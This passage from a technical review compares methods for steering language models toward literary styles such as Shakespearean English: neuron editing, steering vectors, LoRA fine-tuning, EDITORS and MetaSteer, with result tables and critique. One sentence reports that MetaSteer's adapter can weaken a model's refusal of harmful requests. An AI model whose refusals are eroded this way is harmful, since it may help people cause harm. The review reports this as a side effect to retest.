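A neuron with a difference of 0.5 and a gradient of 1 therefore ranks above one with a difference of 2 and a gradient of 0.1. The method keeps the top 10%, or 409 neurons, and adds $\lambda\,\Delta a_k$ to each while the model writes, with $\lambda = 5$. About a quarter of these neurons also respond strongly when the model changes a sentence's content but keeps its style. For those, the method scales the edit according to how sensitive the neuron is to content.

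As written, $G_k$ measures how much the neuron's activation changes with the model's weights. Like probe accuracy, this ranking does not measure how much the output changes with the neuron.

The number 409 is a tenth of 4,096, the length of Llama-3-8B's residual stream vector, so the "neurons" are probably entries in the final stream vector. If so, only a rescaling step and the output vocabulary matrix follow the edit. It would therefore change each word's score by about the same amount at every position, raising the score of "thee" even where it didn't suit the sentence. After an edit to an earlier head, later layers can use context to adjust where archaic words are likely to appear.

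These results are for turning modern sentences into Shakespearean ones. BLEURT is a trained measure of how well a rewrite preserves content. Higher is better for style and BLEURT, and lower is better for perplexity.

| Model and method | Style accuracy (%) | BLEURT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompt | 43.8 | 0.320 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B, modern-style neurons switched off | 45.1 | 0.386 | 135 |
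| Llama-3-8B, NAM-TST | 72.6 | 0.464 | 190 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompt | 73.0 | 0.511 | 117 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NAM-TST | 83.2 | 0.512 | 120 |

The edit looks very effective on Llama, although it makes the text less fluent. But Kong and colleagues took the other Llama scores from an earlier paper, so different prompts or settings may explain part of the gap between those scores and the edit's. On Qwen, NAM-TST raises style accuracy by ten points and barely changes content or fluency. Qwen with only a prompt already does as well as the edited Llama, so trying another model may help as much as editing the first one.

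### Do "literary" neurons produce literary prose?

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons that respond to good prose by comparing GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on GPT-4's imitations of it. Of the 32,768 MLP neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 showed a statistically significant difference. If these neurons produced the style, removing them should have made the model's writing less literary.

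Removing one neuron in layer 21 lowered a score for literary style by 13.4%, and removing five lowered it by 8.0%. But removing ten raised the score by 10.8%, and removing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons which detect literary prose may interfere with writing it.

The experiment is too weak to establish that. The score combines only short words, sentence length and commas, and the test used three prompts, all from the story. In another experiment in the same paper, multiplying the activations of literary neurons by 2.5 raised the share of short words from 38.2% to 46.1% and made sentences longer, with more commas. Both removing and amplifying such neurons therefore seemed to make the writing more like Melville's.

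The unedited sample also reproduces the opening of *Bartleby* almost word for word, so the model may have been reciting the story. The paper gives its largest effect size as 1.4 in the text but 3.12 in a table. The study gives no good reason to edit these neurons, and its mixed results fit the stronger evidence from attention heads that a component can detect a property without controlling it.

### Causal-Steer: a vector without paired texts

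DRESS needs plain and stylised versions of the same answers, while *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) needs only separate collections of text in contrasting styles. *Causal-Steer* uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its frozen weights.

1. Train one LoRA adapter on each collection, with an objective that pulls texts in the same style together and pushes the two styles apart.
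2. Run the same input through the model with and without an adapter. Average the MLP outputs over all the generated tokens and take the difference.
3. Reverse the differences for the unwanted style so that they all point the same way. Project them onto eight principal components, then take their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Outliers affect it less than they affect the mean.
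4. Scale the result to length one, multiply it by an edit strength and add it to the MLP outputs at layers 18–23.

Using the same input in both runs keeps differences between the collections' prompts out of the vector, but it can't remove content the adapter itself has learned. For example, an adapter trained on Shakespeare's plays might make the model mention kings more often as well as use "thou".

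Step 3 may also have the centring problem described earlier for representation engineering, because Wang and colleagues model every difference as the same style vector plus noise.

In a comparison of Causal-Steer with four other methods on formality, GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10. For the baselines that extract activation vectors, the table shows versions that average over all tokens.

| Method | Made formal: formality | Fluency | Made informal: formality | Fluency |
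|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Steer | 8.61 | 8.66 | 2.22 | 7.73 |
| Interpolating between fine-tuned models | 7.58 | 9.37 | 2.40 | 7.70 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 6.83 | 6.25 | 2.30 | 8.08 |
| Representation engineering | 6.38 | 8.47 | 2.80 | 6.68 |
| ITI | 5.86 | 8.26 | 2.71 | 5.12 |

Causal-Steer changes formality the most in both directions, but in each direction another method produces more fluent text. The other main task, making explanations simpler or more complex, is less like style transfer because the content has to change. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Causal-Steer produced the simplest explanations, but they scored only 4.06 for scientific accuracy. Interpolation's explanations were slightly harder but scored 7.26.

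When the researchers recorded only the last token instead of averaging over all of them, the difficulty of "complex" answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.42 to 4.26 and that of "simple" ones rose from 2.77 to 4.73, so the vector no longer controlled complexity. Removing any other part of the method lowered the score for complex answers by about half a point at most. Averaging may be worth trying in other methods, such as DRESS, which records at the last token, although this result comes from MLP outputs and a different task.

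### Fine-tuning on genuine Shakespeare

Fine-tuning for style usually runs into the same shortage of paired texts. Liu and Koehn make the pairs by round-trip translation, taking each Shakespearean sentence into Chinese or German and back into English. This tends to replace unusual wording with ordinary wording. The model then learns to produce the original sentence from the translated one. Translation errors therefore affect only the inputs, and every target is genuine Shakespeare, unlike the targets in DRESS's everyday pairs.

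One study used two A100 GPUs to train a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs made by translating 24,852 Shakespearean sentences into another language and back. The translation systems needed far more training data, with 241 million sentence pairs for Chinese and 1.1 billion for German. At test time, each new sentence is also translated and back-translated before the model restyles it, so that it resembles the training inputs. BLEU then measures how much the wording of the output overlaps with the real Shakespearean line.

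| Method | Style accuracy (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Modern sentence left unchanged | 0.9 | 15.4 |
| Prompt with five examples | 77.1 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuning, no examples | 84.1 | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuning, retrieved examples and a list of terms | 84.2 | 17.4 |
| The same, without the round trip at test time | 73.1 | 18.7 |

Fine-tuning alone improves style by seven points but slightly lowers BLEU. The full version does better on both measures because it also retrieves similar examples and suggests replacements for particular words and names. The prompt baseline included retrieved examples but no suggested replacements, so a better prompt might close part of the gap.

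These scores can't be compared with NAM-TST's because the two studies use different models, classifiers and measures of content, even though both use modern and Shakespearean versions of the plays. Such differences can affect scores a lot, as in the two sets of prompted Llama results, 43.8% and 77.1%.

### Removing content before learning style

Fine-tuning on one author's books can teach a model the author's plots as well as the style. In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) address this with a method, EDITORS, that looks for content directions and removes them. This is nearly the reverse of DRESS, which looks for style directions and edits only those.

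They first have a language model rewrite the training passages as plain statements that keep the events and names. They train a temporary LoRA adapter on these statements and apply SVD to its weight change. The leading $k$ input directions, as the columns of a matrix $V_c$, should carry mostly content. They then discard this adapter and train a new one, $\Delta W$, on the original passages, with those directions removed from its input $x$:

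$$h = (W + \Delta W)(I - V_c V_c^{\top})\,x.$$

They apply this to the matrices that compute the attention queries, keys and values. All the factors in front of $x$ are fixed after training, so a researcher could multiply them into one matrix and run the model at its usual speed.

The task was to write new passages in the style of authors from a collection of 30, with the content given in the prompt. BLEU here measures overlap with the author's training text, so a lower score means less copying.

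| Method | Style similarity | Content preserved | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |
| EDITORS, started from an adapter trained on the authors' text | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the method's design. Starting from an adapter that has already learned the authors' passages barely changes the style score, but it makes the model ignore the requested content and copy more. Increasing the number of content directions removed, $k$, from 4 to 16 raised content preservation from 54.7 to 69.5, with little effect on style.

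The absolute style scores are less convincing. Wang and colleagues used six classifiers to judge style, four of them built with EDITORS. The other two ranked the methods in the same order, but identified the right author of real passages from this collection only 43% and 53% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, so its results are weak evidence of how well prompting works now. They do show the usual advantage of prompting, that the model writes about what the user asked for.

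Fine-tuning can also satisfy human readers. Trained readers preferred human writers' imitations of authors to those by models prompted with 20 excerpts, but when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the authors' books, readers preferred the model's imitations. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens on average as prompting.

Smaller fine-tuning sets can be enough for a general period style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* found that a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples produced text that fooled an automated judge, though people could still tell it from authentic text. Training a model from scratch on old texts avoids modern habits more thoroughly, but Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used 54 billion tokens for this in *A Language Model from 1913*. Shakespeare wrote less than a million words,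 so training from scratch could work for a period but not for one author.

### MetaSteer: training once for many styles

Most of these methods need a new vector or adapter for each style. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, train one adapter to handle any concept that a user names. It changes the matrices that compute the queries, keys, values and outputs in every attention layer:

$$\tilde W = W + \lambda A B^{\top},$$

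where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. The training data contain instructions, each with a concept, a preferred answer that expresses it and a worse answer. The adapter learns to make the preferred answers more likely. Its weights are the same for every concept, so the concept has to reach the model as text. MetaSteer is therefore closer to fine-tuning a model to follow style requests than to adding a style vector.

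MetaSteer beat AxBench's prompting method on all six models when tested on concepts it had not seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B's overall score was 1.55 out of 2 with MetaSteer and 1.32 with the prompt, while Qwen3-4B's was 1.59 and 1.53. But on five of the six models, answers followed the user's instruction less well with MetaSteer than with the prompt. Jafari and colleagues also found that MetaSteer's adapter can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They did not test literary style, and AxBench doesn't measure whether an answer keeps the meaning of the unedited answer.

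### Choosing an approach

A prompt is the best thing to try first for a well-known style, a small number of answers or any closed model. It needs no preparation, and a newer model with a prompt may match the style better than an older model that has been edited. If the prompt includes examples of a little-known author's writing, the user should check the output for sentences copied from them.

Steering is worthwhile when an open model has to write thousands of answers in one style, or when examples in the prompt would fill too much of the model's context. It also suits users who want to adjust the style's strength or switch it off for some answers. Users who have contrast pairs can use DRESS or a difference of means. If they have only unpaired text, they can use mean-centring, which requires no training, or Causal-Steer, which requires a LoRA adapter. Autoencoder features are practical only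 if a suitable autoencoder already exists.

Fine-tuning works better when the style is permanent and there is plenty of the author's text to train on, particularly if readers will judge the result closely. If that text has no plain versions to pair with it, round-trip translation can produce them. When the model has to write about new subjects, EDITORS is a better starting point than ordinary fine-tuning because it copies less and keeps more of the requested content. MetaSteer is better suited to a service whose users ask for many different styles, provided the developers retest the model's refusals after training.

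A user who needs a closed model's knowledge and an unusual style can combine two models. The closed model answers in plain English, and an open model fine-tuned by round-trip translation restyles the answer. This requires a second generation for every answer, and the user still has to check that the rewrite has not changed the facts.
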